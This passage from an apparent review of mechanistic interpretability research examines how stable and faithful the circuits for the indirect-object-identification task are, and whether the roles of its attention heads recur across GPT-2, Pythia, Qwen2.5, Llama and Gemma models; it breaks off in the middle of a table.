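Strangely, circuits from different bootstrap samples are less alike than circuits from entirely new prompts, even though any two bootstrap samples share many prompts. The figures in brackets suggest that the columns describe different kinds of circuits. In the Llama models, the bootstrap circuits' outputs differed from the model's on two thirds of the prompts, so these circuits barely explain its behavior, and their instability may not carry over to better circuits. They were probably also tiny, since the IOI circuits in a related experiment on the instruct model, with similar error rates, had only 3 to 12 connections. Two circuits of six connections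 that share four of them have an index of only 0.5.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average index under bootstrapping is above 0.8. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small scores below that. Some circuits pass. For subject-verb agreement, all 100 searches in GPT-2 small returned the same circuit. Instability does not prove that a model has several mechanisms. The researchers point out that some of it could come from small samples or from the approximation, and better estimates would remove that part.

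### Changing the settings of the search

A search also involves settings unrelated to the task, such as whether to sum a connection's scores or take their median. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these settings on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Two combinations returned the same six connections, and the other five circuits each shared only one or two connections with those six. But all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so changing the settings mostly replaced one poor circuit with another.

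A larger experiment on GPT-2 small is more reassuring. The task was to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. The searches, run with many different settings, found 330 circuits, which together included only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections, or about 1.4%. Only seven connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, so the searches disagreed about which of the 464 to include.

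*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two similar results for IOI in GPT-2 small. The first uses ACDC, an automatic method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. Since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, the researchers shuffled the order in which ACDC visited them. The resulting circuits averaged 353 connections, but only 174 connections appeared in every circuit, and 608 appeared in at least one. The second result uses edge attribution patching. Changing the names in the prompts was enough to change the circuit, and larger circuits overlapped less.

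### Searching for a second circuit on purpose

These experiments show how much circuits differ by accident. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also tried to make them differ as much as possible. Its search gives every connection a switch and trains the switches to find a small circuit that chooses the right name and without which the rest of the network fails at the task. A second search adds a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. All connections outside the circuit carry zeros, which is harsher than mean ablation.

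For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the right name on 100% of prompts, but they shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although the paper describes it as close to chance.

The researchers conclude that a model contains many circuits for a task, all active in normal operation, and that no single one is *the* mechanism. One of their own measurements makes this harder to accept. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance. The second circuit did not simply take over, even though 1,193 of its 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 connections it shared with the first circuit are vital to it, or the connections outside both circuits interfere with it.

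The search may also find routes that the model hardly uses, because it rewards any set of connections that puts the right name ahead of the wrong one. Results from Edge Pruning, another method that trains switches, suggest that this contributes to the variety among circuits. When the researchers trained it only to produce the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an index of 0.064. When they trained it to match the model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, the lowest index was 0.340. The stricter definition of the behavior removed much of the variety, though far from all of it.

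They also ran their own search 20 times. Without the penalty on overlap, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one circuit, and 20 of them appeared in all 20 circuits. With the penalty, 11 connections appeared in all 20. These numbers are small, but the measure is very strict. A connection that each search finds with 90% probability has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 circuits.

### A circuit with three connections

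The 11 shared connections alone chose the right name on over 90% of prompts. The researchers then looked for the smallest subset that still worked and found a chain of three connections, which was right 86.7% of the time:

input → first MLP → head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name mover heads, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. In this circuit it receives input only for its values, not its queries or keys, so it should attend evenly across the sentence. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score about twice as much. If this inference from the circuit's connections is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, without anything resembling the S-inhibition heads. DoubleIO prompts, in which both names appear twice, would be a good test.

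The full model doesn't depend on this route. Removing any one of the route's three connections from the model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, which is puzzling because removing one should already break the route.

When the researchers barred the search from using these three connections, it could no longer find a circuit with an accuracy above 80% on the usual mixture of name orders. It did find accurate circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts separately, so the researchers infer that none of the three connections is indispensable. But separating the name orders makes the task much easier. The right answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and the second in BABA prompts, so a circuit could score perfectly on either set without detecting that any name is repeated. These circuits would need to be tested on the opposite order before they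 could count as alternatives for IOI.

### Consistency across examples and specificity to a task

All the circuits described so far come from averages over many prompts. Li and Subramani instead extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of heads and MLPs. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of them. With EAP-IG, this shared set made up 88.6% of an individual circuit in the median case across tasks and models. When they required a component to appear in every individual circuit, the average fell to 38.5%.

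A circuit's components are thus fairly consistent across prompts, but many are MLPs that seem to serve every task. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits, so they contained few of the attention heads that matter in the IOI literature. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Only three of these were heads, one of which mostly attends to the start-of-text token.

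Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit matters by comparing the damage from disabling it with the damage from disabling a random set of components of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs. Disabling the IOI circuit did more damage than disabling a random set. They then disabled only the components that were in the IOI circuit but not in another task's circuit. This did little more damage to IOI than disabling a random set, and it hurt the other tasks at least as much as it hurt IOI. At this level of detail, they found hardly anything specific to IOI.

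The pattern reversed for circuits built from individual neurons inside the MLPs. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than disabling another task's. But the shared neurons made up only 3.9% of an individual circuit. IOI was an exception, because disabling its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This is plausible because IOI depends mainly on moving names between positions, which attention heads do.

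### One faithful circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues showed why faithfulness, like overlap, can mislead. Besides the mixture of addition and box prompts in Llama, they mixed IOI with sequence completion in GPT-2 small. In sequence completion, the prompt repeats a list of names several times and the model has to supply the next one. They searched for a circuit on each task and on an even mixture, always with 600 prompts and 5% of the model's connections.

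| Circuit found on | Score on IOI | Score on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequences | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Even mixture | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The sequence circuit does worse on IOI than the empty circuit, so the two tasks need different connections. But, as in the Llama mixture, the combined circuit does as well on each task as that task's own circuit.

Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 27% appear in both single-task circuits, 39% only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains about two thirds of the IOI circuit. It lacks the other third and still scored 0.63. A fixed budget of 5% evidently leaves room for connections that contribute little, which allows a second mechanism to fit in. This room also helps to explain why repeated searches for one task return different lists of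 connections.

The mixed circuit can do well on IOI even when fewer than half the prompts are IOI prompts. With 30% IOI prompts, it reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score, and with 40% it matched that score. The result also held when the search ablated each connection directly. The mixed circuit then scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequences, while the sequence circuit scored −0.15 on IOI.

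Circuits found on mixed prompts do not always cover both tasks. In Llama, with the simpler form of edge attribution patching, a circuit found on mixed addition and box prompts scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes. Rai and colleagues therefore say that two mechanisms can merge without affecting faithfulness, not that they always do.

### The prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong

An average score can also hide what a circuit does on individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the prompts where GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name, which were 884 of the 100,000 standard IOI prompts in their test set. They compared the original 26 heads with circuits found by three automatic methods, using mean ablation for all of them.

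| Circuit | Size | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so flipping a coin would reproduce half the errors. The circuits do worse than that because they usually give the right answer where the model fails. Even the EAP-IG circuit, which contains a fifth of the model's connections, reproduces less than half the errors.

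The model tends to make errors by narrow margins, where a small disturbance could change the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched each error with a right answer that the model had chosen by an equally narrow margin. The original circuit reproduced 94.9% of these right answers and 14.8% of the errors, so narrow margins are not the main reason it fails to reproduce most errors.

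They then looked for the missing parts, using another 60,000 prompts to decide which heads to restore and at which positions. The final version added 63 combinations of head and position to the original circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while the share of right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Adding similar combinations at random raised the share of errors reproduced to between 17% and 41%. Shifting the scores toward the repeated name, with the same loss of right answers, raised it to 20%.

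The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. In one, GPT-2 small completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads had taken from the object (here "bone") with information from the word "snack", the circuit switched to the right answer in 107 of the 137 cases. Much of this effect passed through the S-inhibition heads. The object therefore affects how strongly the model avoids the repeated name, although the three-step algorithm doesn't refer to objects.

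A circuit can therefore transfer between prompts with a high average score and still miss influences that decide individual answers. The added heads are also active when the model is not about to fail, and they presumably affect other prompts where the margin is too wide for them to change the answer.

### How the ablation method changes the score

In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed how much the IOI circuit's score depends on the test. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of model components and found that no two had used the same combination of testing choices. They argued that no choice is neutral, because the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation, unlike mean ablation, removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must also compute that.

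They demonstrated the point on tiny transformers that programmers had compiled from a known algorithm, so the correct circuit was known. One of these models calculates the fraction of letters so far that are x. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but replacing it with zero breaks the model. An earlier study had tested three search methods that used values from other inputs, but graded them against the list of connections needed under zero ablation. All three seemed to make mistakes. They scored perfectly when graded against the list of connections needed when values are replaced with those from other inputs.

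Later work has confirmed how sensitive the scores are. Zhang and colleagues tested the same 26 heads with three kinds of replacement values:

| Replacement values | Faithfulness | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over three-name prompts | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Values from one three-name prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to match the model's output | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

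In the middle row, the circuit reproduces more errors mainly because it makes more errors of every kind. The choice of replacement values also affects which circuit a search finds. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ACDC kept an average of 353 connections with values from another prompt and 2,195 with zeros, at the same removal threshold.

Some results are less fragile. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros as the replacement values, and the drops in accuracy had a 0.97 correlation with the original ones. This is likely because replacement values matter more when an experiment replaces more of the model. Li and Subramani disabled the circuit and left most of the model running, whereas a faithfulness test replaces nearly everything except the circuit.

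### Controls for a claim of "same" or "different"

Before claiming that two kinds of prompt have different circuits, a study has to rule out that the searches would have differed anyway. The simplest control is to split the prompts of each kind at random, search each part, and repeat this with several splits. The circuits found should overlap clearly less between the two kinds than within each kind. The search method, the circuit's size, the companion prompts and the replacement values have to stay the same throughout. For methods that train switches, the repeats should also use different random starting points.

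A failed transfer also calls for repeated searches, because the noise floor that Rai and colleagues used leaves out variation between searches. Finding several circuits with each kind of prompt and testing them all on both kinds would account for that variation.

Random circuits of the same size and composition show how much of the effect comes from size alone. Claims that two circuits are the same need a stricter comparison with circuits for unrelated tasks, preferably counting attention heads separately from MLPs.

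High faithfulness on pooled prompts can't show that a model uses the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, because the circuit could contain a separate mechanism for each. That claim also requires the circuit found on each kind of prompt to be faithful on the other. If both transfers succeed, a further check is to keep only the connections that the two circuits share. If these alone remain faithful on both kinds of prompt, two separate mechanisms can't explain the result unless each original circuit already contained both.

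Finally, the comparison should include individual answers as well as averages, with the model's errors counted separately. GPT-2 small makes so few errors on standard IOI prompts that collecting enough of them takes tens of thousands of prompts. Harder variants, such as the filler prompts, require far fewer.

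## Looking for the same head roles in GPT-2 medium, Pythia and Qwen

In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 is a name mover head. GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, also has a head 9.9, but Merullo and colleagues found that it is an induction head. Training starts from random weights, so heads with the same number in different models need not have the same role, and researchers have to match heads across models in some other way.

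### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five kinds of correspondence. It uses neuroscience as a model, since brains also differ in their details and neuroscientists still compare them. The examples here apply the five kinds to IOI.

| Correspondence | What the two models share | Example |
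|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the heads do | Both models have heads that copy the name they attend to |
| Developmental | When the heads appear in training | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of text |
| Positional | Where the heads are | These heads are in the last third of the layers |
| Relational | How the heads interact with others | S-inhibition heads steer these heads |
| Configurational | The geometry of the weights or activations | The weights of these heads lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

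Two circuits must correspond functionally to count as doing the same thing, and Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, thinks this is probably the only kind of correspondence they need. The other four kinds can strengthen the case. Trott's practical test for functional correspondence is whether disabling each circuit changes its model's behavior in a similar way.

Trott then looked for developmental and positional correspondence in heads that attend to the previous token. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains two such heads, 2.2 and 4.11. The experiment used Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained on the same text and released with snapshots from many points in training. At each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, Trott compared nine models that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights.

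In models of all sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The head's layer was much less predictable. In the smallest model, it formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. If retraining the same model can move a head to another layer, a difference in layer between two models is weak evidence of a difference in mechanism. But Trott measured only attention, so these heads could still differ in what they copy and how the model uses it.

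### The circuit in GPT-2 medium

Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small performs poorly on the other task they wanted to study, naming the color of an object. Before comparing the tasks, they had to find the IOI circuit again in the larger model.

They used 1,000 prompts, and GPT-2 medium preferred the right name in every one. In a typical prompt, Matthew and Robert have fun at school, and the text ends with "Robert gave a ring to", so the right answer is "Matthew". In the companion prompt, Matthew gives the ring, so the right answer becomes "Robert". They then worked backward from the output in three rounds of path patching:

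1. Patching from each head directly to the logits revealed the name mover heads and one negative name mover head.
2. Patching from each head into the queries of five name mover heads revealed the S-inhibition heads. Choosing a different subset of name mover heads made no noticeable difference.
3. Patching from each head into the values of the S-inhibition heads revealed duplicate token and induction heads.

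| Role | GPT-2 small (12 layers) | GPT-2 medium (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 and others |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 and others |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 19.1 |

(The paper mostly gives the third S-inhibition head as 13.13, but part of an appendix has 13.14.)

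The roles come in the same order in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The S-inhibition heads are a little past the middle of GPT-2 small and at the middle of GPT-2 medium, and the name mover heads follow them in both. The two circuits therefore correspond in relative position but not in layer number.

Tests of individual heads support functional correspondence. The more attention a name mover head in GPT-2 medium pays to a name, the more its output promotes that name. The important heads from the third round also scored highly on a standard test for duplicate token and induction heads that uses repeated random text. The path patching shows relational correspondence, because each class of heads affects the next through the same inputs as in GPT-2 small.

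Merullo and colleagues write that all the components of the original circuit are active in GPT-2 medium. Their evidence is weakest for the previous token heads. These heads act on the word after the giver's first mention, and the prompt and its companion are identical up to that point, so patching the heads would have no effect. Wang and colleagues had found them in a further round of patching, using companion prompts with three names. The replication also measured the effects and attention patterns of heads, not the faithfulness of the whole circuit, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-2 medium's performance the heads could reproduce on their own.

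### A negative head that helps

The two circuits differ most in their negative name mover heads. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the score of the right answer, opposing the rest of the circuit. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 attends only to the second mention of the giver, "Robert", and lowers the score of the wrong answer. It contributed more to the logit difference than any other head in the first round of path patching.

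To find out how 19.1 selects the giver, Merullo and colleagues patched into its queries. The heads with the largest effects were 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, so the heads that control 19.1 are mostly different from those that control the name mover heads. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in what 16.0 and 18.2 attend to. In GPT-2 small, both kinds of mover heads attend to the right name. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model's size may let it control the two kinds separately, but say this needs more work.

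Results from Pythia make size a less likely explanation. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pythia models also have heads that help by lowering the wrong name's score. The paper calls these copy suppression heads because they suppress an earlier word that the model is already likely to predict. By the time they act, both names are likely predictions, and they lower the score of the one that occurs more often. In Pythia-160M, S-inhibition heads steer the name mover heads but not the copy suppression heads, a separation much like the one in GPT-2 medium. Yet Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, the same as GPT-2 small.

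Whether head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium has the same role as 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small depends on how narrowly we define the role. All three heads lower the score of the name they attend to. But if the definition also includes which name they attend to, the heads in the two models have opposite roles in IOI. Listing all three as "negative name movers" can hide this difference.

### Pythia models during training

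Tigges and colleagues studied whether a circuit found at the end of training also describes the model earlier in training. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) spread over 300 billion tokens of training. They also measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters, but searching for circuits in the two largest would have taken too much computation.

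Pythia-70M never learned IOI. The other models eventually reached similar logit differences. Those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models learned it at a pace closer to Pythia-160M's.

To decide which heads had which roles, Tigges and colleagues adapted tests from earlier studies:

- For name mover heads, they used the copying test of Wang and colleagues. A head needed a score above 10%.
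- For copy suppression heads, they ablated everything a head does except copy suppression. What remained had to account for more than 10% of the head's effect on predictions in ordinary text.
- For S-inhibition heads, they removed the position signal but kept the token signal. This had to lower the logit difference, reduce the name mover heads' attention to the recipient and increase their attention to the giver.
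- Induction and duplicate token heads needed above-average scores on repeated text, and the researchers also examined their attention patterns by hand.

The first threshold is low, given that the name mover heads in GPT-2 small score over 95%. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary. They also required that ablating a head reduce the logit difference, which probably excluded many of the heads that passed the first threshold.

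The next step was to measure how much of the processing these heads account for. At each stage of the circuit, the researchers calculated

share = effect of heads with the expected role / effect of all heads

For example, if the effects of all heads on the queries of the name mover heads add up to 4, and the S-inhibition heads account for 3 of that, their share is 75%. The effects are absolute values, so helpful and harmful effects can't cancel.

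They calculated this share for the effect of name mover and copy suppression heads on the output, the effect of S-inhibition heads on the name mover heads, and the effect of induction and duplicate token heads on the S-inhibition heads. They did this for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using every checkpoint after the circuit had formed in Pythia-160M and about a third of them in the larger models. The shares were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the effect on the output, and stayed roughly level throughout training.

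Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover head after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model's performance did not fall. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small can compensate in a similar way when researchers disable the usual ones, but Tigges and colleagues did not test whether the same mechanism is responsible in Pythia.

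Name mover heads also appeared at similar points in training, after 2 to 8 billion tokens, in all the models that learned the task. The main exception to the shared roles is that Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate token heads found in the larger models' circuits. In GPT-2 small, duplicate token heads and induction heads provide two routes for the same information, so a model could do without one of them and still follow the same algorithm.

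The results from Tigges and colleagues are the best evidence that the roles in the IOI circuit are not peculiar to GPT-2, but they are weaker evidence for a single algorithm. Because the heads were classified again at each checkpoint, a steady share of the effect from heads with the expected roles shows that such heads were always present, but not that they exchanged the same signals. At some stages, up to about half of the effect came from heads without a recognized role, so another mechanism could have been involved. Franco and colleagues found that the circuits in GPT-2 small separate by name order much more clearly than those in Pythia-160M, so two models with similar roles may still process the same sentence differently. Because the Pythia models share their training text and most of their design, agreement among them is also less surprising than agreement with a model from another developer.

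Some roles may be more stable than others. On a copying task in Pythia models, Makou and colleagues found that previous token heads and heads with induction attention patterns are concentrated in the part of the circuit shared by all input types. These heads are useful in almost any text, whereas S-inhibition heads are more specialized.

### Larger models, larger circuits

Tigges and colleagues also measured circuit size. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, and counted its heads and MLPs. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.72 for IOI and ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 for three other tasks.

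They suggest that in larger models, more heads share each role, and the heads do not necessarily become more specialized. GPT-2 medium fits this pattern, with at least six name mover heads compared with three in GPT-2 small. But the IOI correlation of 0.72 comes from only six model sizes, too few for it to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Circuit size also fluctuated during training, sometimes considerably, while the shares for each role stayed level. Circuit size is therefore a poor guide to whether the algorithm has changed.

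The circuit's components were more stable across training in larger models. Tigges and colleagues compared each checkpoint's circuit with those before it and found higher Jaccard indices and fewer abrupt changes in the larger models than in the models with 70 and 160 million parameters.

### Pythia and Qwen2.5

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. The study compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters.

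In Pythia, as in GPT-2, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, which saves memory when the model runs. Several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads and four key-value heads per layer, so seven query heads share each key-value head.

Venkatesh ablated each head on 20 IOI sentences and ranked the heads by how much the logit difference fell. Venkatesh then removed heads in that order, on 500 sentences, until the logit difference had fallen by 80%. The last column of the table shows how many query heads these removals silence.

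| Model | Logit difference | Layer of the top head | Removals for 80% damage | Query heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

One removal was enough in every Qwen2.5 model, and the number in Pythia did not grow steadily with model size. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that removal made the model prefer the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.03. Venkatesh found a similar contrast on random repeated text, where the two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 removals and the Qwen2.5 models needed two to six.

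However, single-head ablations aren't equivalent in the two families, because ablating one key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables all the query heads that share it, as Venkatesh explains in an appendix. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five highest-ranked heads for IOI belong to the same group, as we would expect if the ranking were measuring the same ablation five times. Counted in query heads, the Qwen2.5 circuits are no more concentrated than those in Pythia. The shared bottleneck is a real property of these models, and Venkatesh treats it as the cause of the concentration, but it doesn't show that fewer heads take part in the task. An experiment could test this by ablating the output of one query head at a time and leaving the shared values intact.

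Another reason for doubt is that the top heads in the two larger Qwen2.5 models are in layer 0, where heads can't read the output of other heads. They therefore can't be name mover heads like those in GPT-2, which depend on the output of S-inhibition heads. They could be early duplicate token heads, like head 0.1 in GPT-2 small. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablating the same key-value head also reduced accuracy on factual prompts such as "The capital of France is" to 1.7%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks also share a key-value head. These heads may therefore do basic processing that the model needs for almost any text.

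As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle layers, which did no damage. Since every later layer depends on layer 0, a better control would be another head in layer 0, or a test of how well the model predicts ordinary text after the removal. The top head in Qwen2.5-0.5B is a more plausible part of an IOI circuit because it is in the last layer and is not the top head for facts.

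The measurements are also rough. The logit differences range from 0.29 to 1.37, which correspond to odds between about 1.3 to 1 and 4 to 1. GPT-2 small's difference is 3.56, so a circuit in these models has much less behavior to explain. Ranking heads on only 20 sentences adds noise. Removing the top head from Qwen2.5-0.5B lowered the logit difference by 0.77 in the ranking but by 0.54 in a later check. The test on repeated text found no working induction heads in Pythia-160M, although Tigges and colleagues had identified induction heads in that model's IOI circuit.

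Even without these problems, two families would be too few to isolate the effect of attention type, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods. Venkatesh acknowledges that the question requires matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

The result is compatible with the finding that larger Pythia models have larger circuits, because Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that can perform the task, while Venkatesh looked for the smallest set whose removal disrupts it. These sets can differ widely in size. A circuit may need dozens of heads and fail when one is removed, or it may have backup heads, as in GPT-2 small, and still work after several are removed. Venkatesh did not test what any of the heads do, so the study can't show whether Pythia and Qwen2.5 have the same head roles.

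### Faithful circuits in Llama, Gemma and Qwen

The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares methods for finding circuits, and IOI is one of its tasks. The benchmark covers GPT-2 small and three newer models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The table shows how often each model completes the sentence with the right name and how closely its circuits match the full model.

| Model | Accuracy | Distance, EAP-IG circuits | Distance, random circuits |
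|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 0.01 | 0.74 |

These accuracy figures are not comparable with most earlier ones. Here the model is scored as correct only if it produces the right name as its next word, even if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. That is presumably why GPT-2 small scores 92% here and over 99% when only the two names are compared. Llama's low figure therefore doesn't mean that it ranks the wrong name above the right one in 29% of prompts.

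Mueller and colleagues measure the faithfulness of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They plot faithfulness against size, and the distance is the area between this curve and a perfect score of 1. A distance of 0 would mean that the circuits matched the model at every size. By this measure, EAP-IG finds IOI circuits that closely match all four models, and the match is closest in Llama.

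These scores are not very informative about small circuits, though. Circuits with more than 20% of a model's connections make up 80% of the scale over which the area is calculated, so a method could do poorly on circuits with 1% of the connections and still get a distance close to 0. The original 26 heads were useful because people could examine each one, which is hardly possible for a circuit with a fifth of Llama's connections.

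A low distance doesn't guarantee that the method ranks the right connections highest, either. To test this, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform IOI with a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. Guessing would give 50% on average. The version of EAP-IG in the table above scored 71%, and another version scored 81%. Patching each connection directly scored only 28%, although its circuits in GPT-2 small had a distance of 0.02. They suggest that patching may have scored poorly because it is so slow that they used fewer examples. They also note that it estimates the effect of each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

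None of this identifies what the heads in the newer models do. The benchmark's second part tests whether a particular place in a model carries a particular piece of information. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues ran these tests only on the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small, and left identifying heads in the other three models to future work. They note that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

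A faithful circuit in Llama could contain duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads, or it could select the right name in another way. The chain of three connections in GPT-2 small, for example, usually chose the right name without any S-inhibition heads. To show that Llama's heads have the same roles, researchers would have to test whether heads in its circuit copy the names they attend to, and whether earlier heads steer them away from the repeated name, as Merullo and colleagues did for GPT-2 medium and Tigges and colleagues did for Pythia. Rai and colleagues showed which prompts their circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct work on, but did not identify the roles of the heads, so those circuits need the same tests.

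## Comparing models by shared subspaces instead of heads

The replications in GPT-2 medium and Pythia matched heads by their roles. But all the heads in a model write to the same residual stream, so researchers can also compare the information in the stream without matching heads. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) does this for IOI in six models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (9 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion).

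A simpler experiment shows why comparing subspaces might work. Schiffman trained three tiny transformers, with different random starting weights, on sequences from a four-state random process. In each model, a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional hidden state was enough for the task. These subspaces pointed in almost unrelated directions, so comparing the weights would have suggested three different solutions. But the contents of the subspaces matched almost perfectly after a change of coordinates.

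### Extracting a core

Schiffman calls such a subspace an algorithmic core. For IOI, the search uses 12,000 pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats. In the standard example, John gives Mary the drink in one prompt, and Mary gives it to John in the other. The search has four steps at a given token and layer.

1. Record the residual stream for both prompts and take the difference. Directions with large differences are active.
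2. Compute the gradient of the logit difference between the two names with respect to the stream. Directions with large gradients are relevant to the answer.
3. Stack the differences in a matrix H and the gradients in a matrix J, and apply singular value decomposition to their product: H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ.
4. Map the first r columns of U back into the stream. The resulting directions, Hᵀ Uᵣ, span the core.

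A direction ranks highly only if the residual stream varies a lot along it and later layers use it.

Three interventions then test the core. Here h is the state of the stream, μ is its average and P is the projection onto the core:

- Keep only the core: μ + P(h − μ)
- Remove the core: h − P(h − μ)
- Flip the core: h − 2P(h − μ)

A core is sufficient if the model still chooses the right name when only the core is left. It is necessary if removing it reduces the model's accuracy to roughly chance. Flipping it should make the model choose the other name.

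The score is the AUC, which here is the probability that the model favors the first-mentioned name more strongly in a prompt where that name is right than in a prompt where it is wrong. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the preferences have reversed. The AUC depends only on the ranking of prompts, so a core that shrank every logit difference to a tenth of its size would still score 1. These scores are therefore not comparable with the faithfulness of a circuit.

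### Two sites

Schiffman first looked for a core only at END. In all six models, 7 to 21 dimensions were sufficient, and flipping them reversed the answer. But with them removed, the AUC was still 0.80 to 1.00, so the rest of the model could do the task without them.

Adding a second site at S2 solved most of this problem. In GPT-2 small, both sites fit the known circuit well. The S2 core comes just after layer 5, by which point the duplicate token heads and three of the four induction heads have acted. The END core comes just after layer 8, between the last S-inhibition heads and the first name mover heads.

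The smallest sufficient cores at the two sites have a combined 6 to 51 dimensions. The smallest cores that are also necessary have 16 to 143, less than 5% of the width of the stream. Schiffman extracted them from prompts with 165 sentence frames, then tested them on 1,026 prompts with 27 new frames and 40 new names, and on 1,020 prompts from the 15 original templates. Layer numbers in the table start at 1.

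| Model | Width of stream | Layers (S2, END) | Core dimensions (S2 + END) | AUC without core, new frames | AUC without core, original templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 6, 9 | 14 + 2 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
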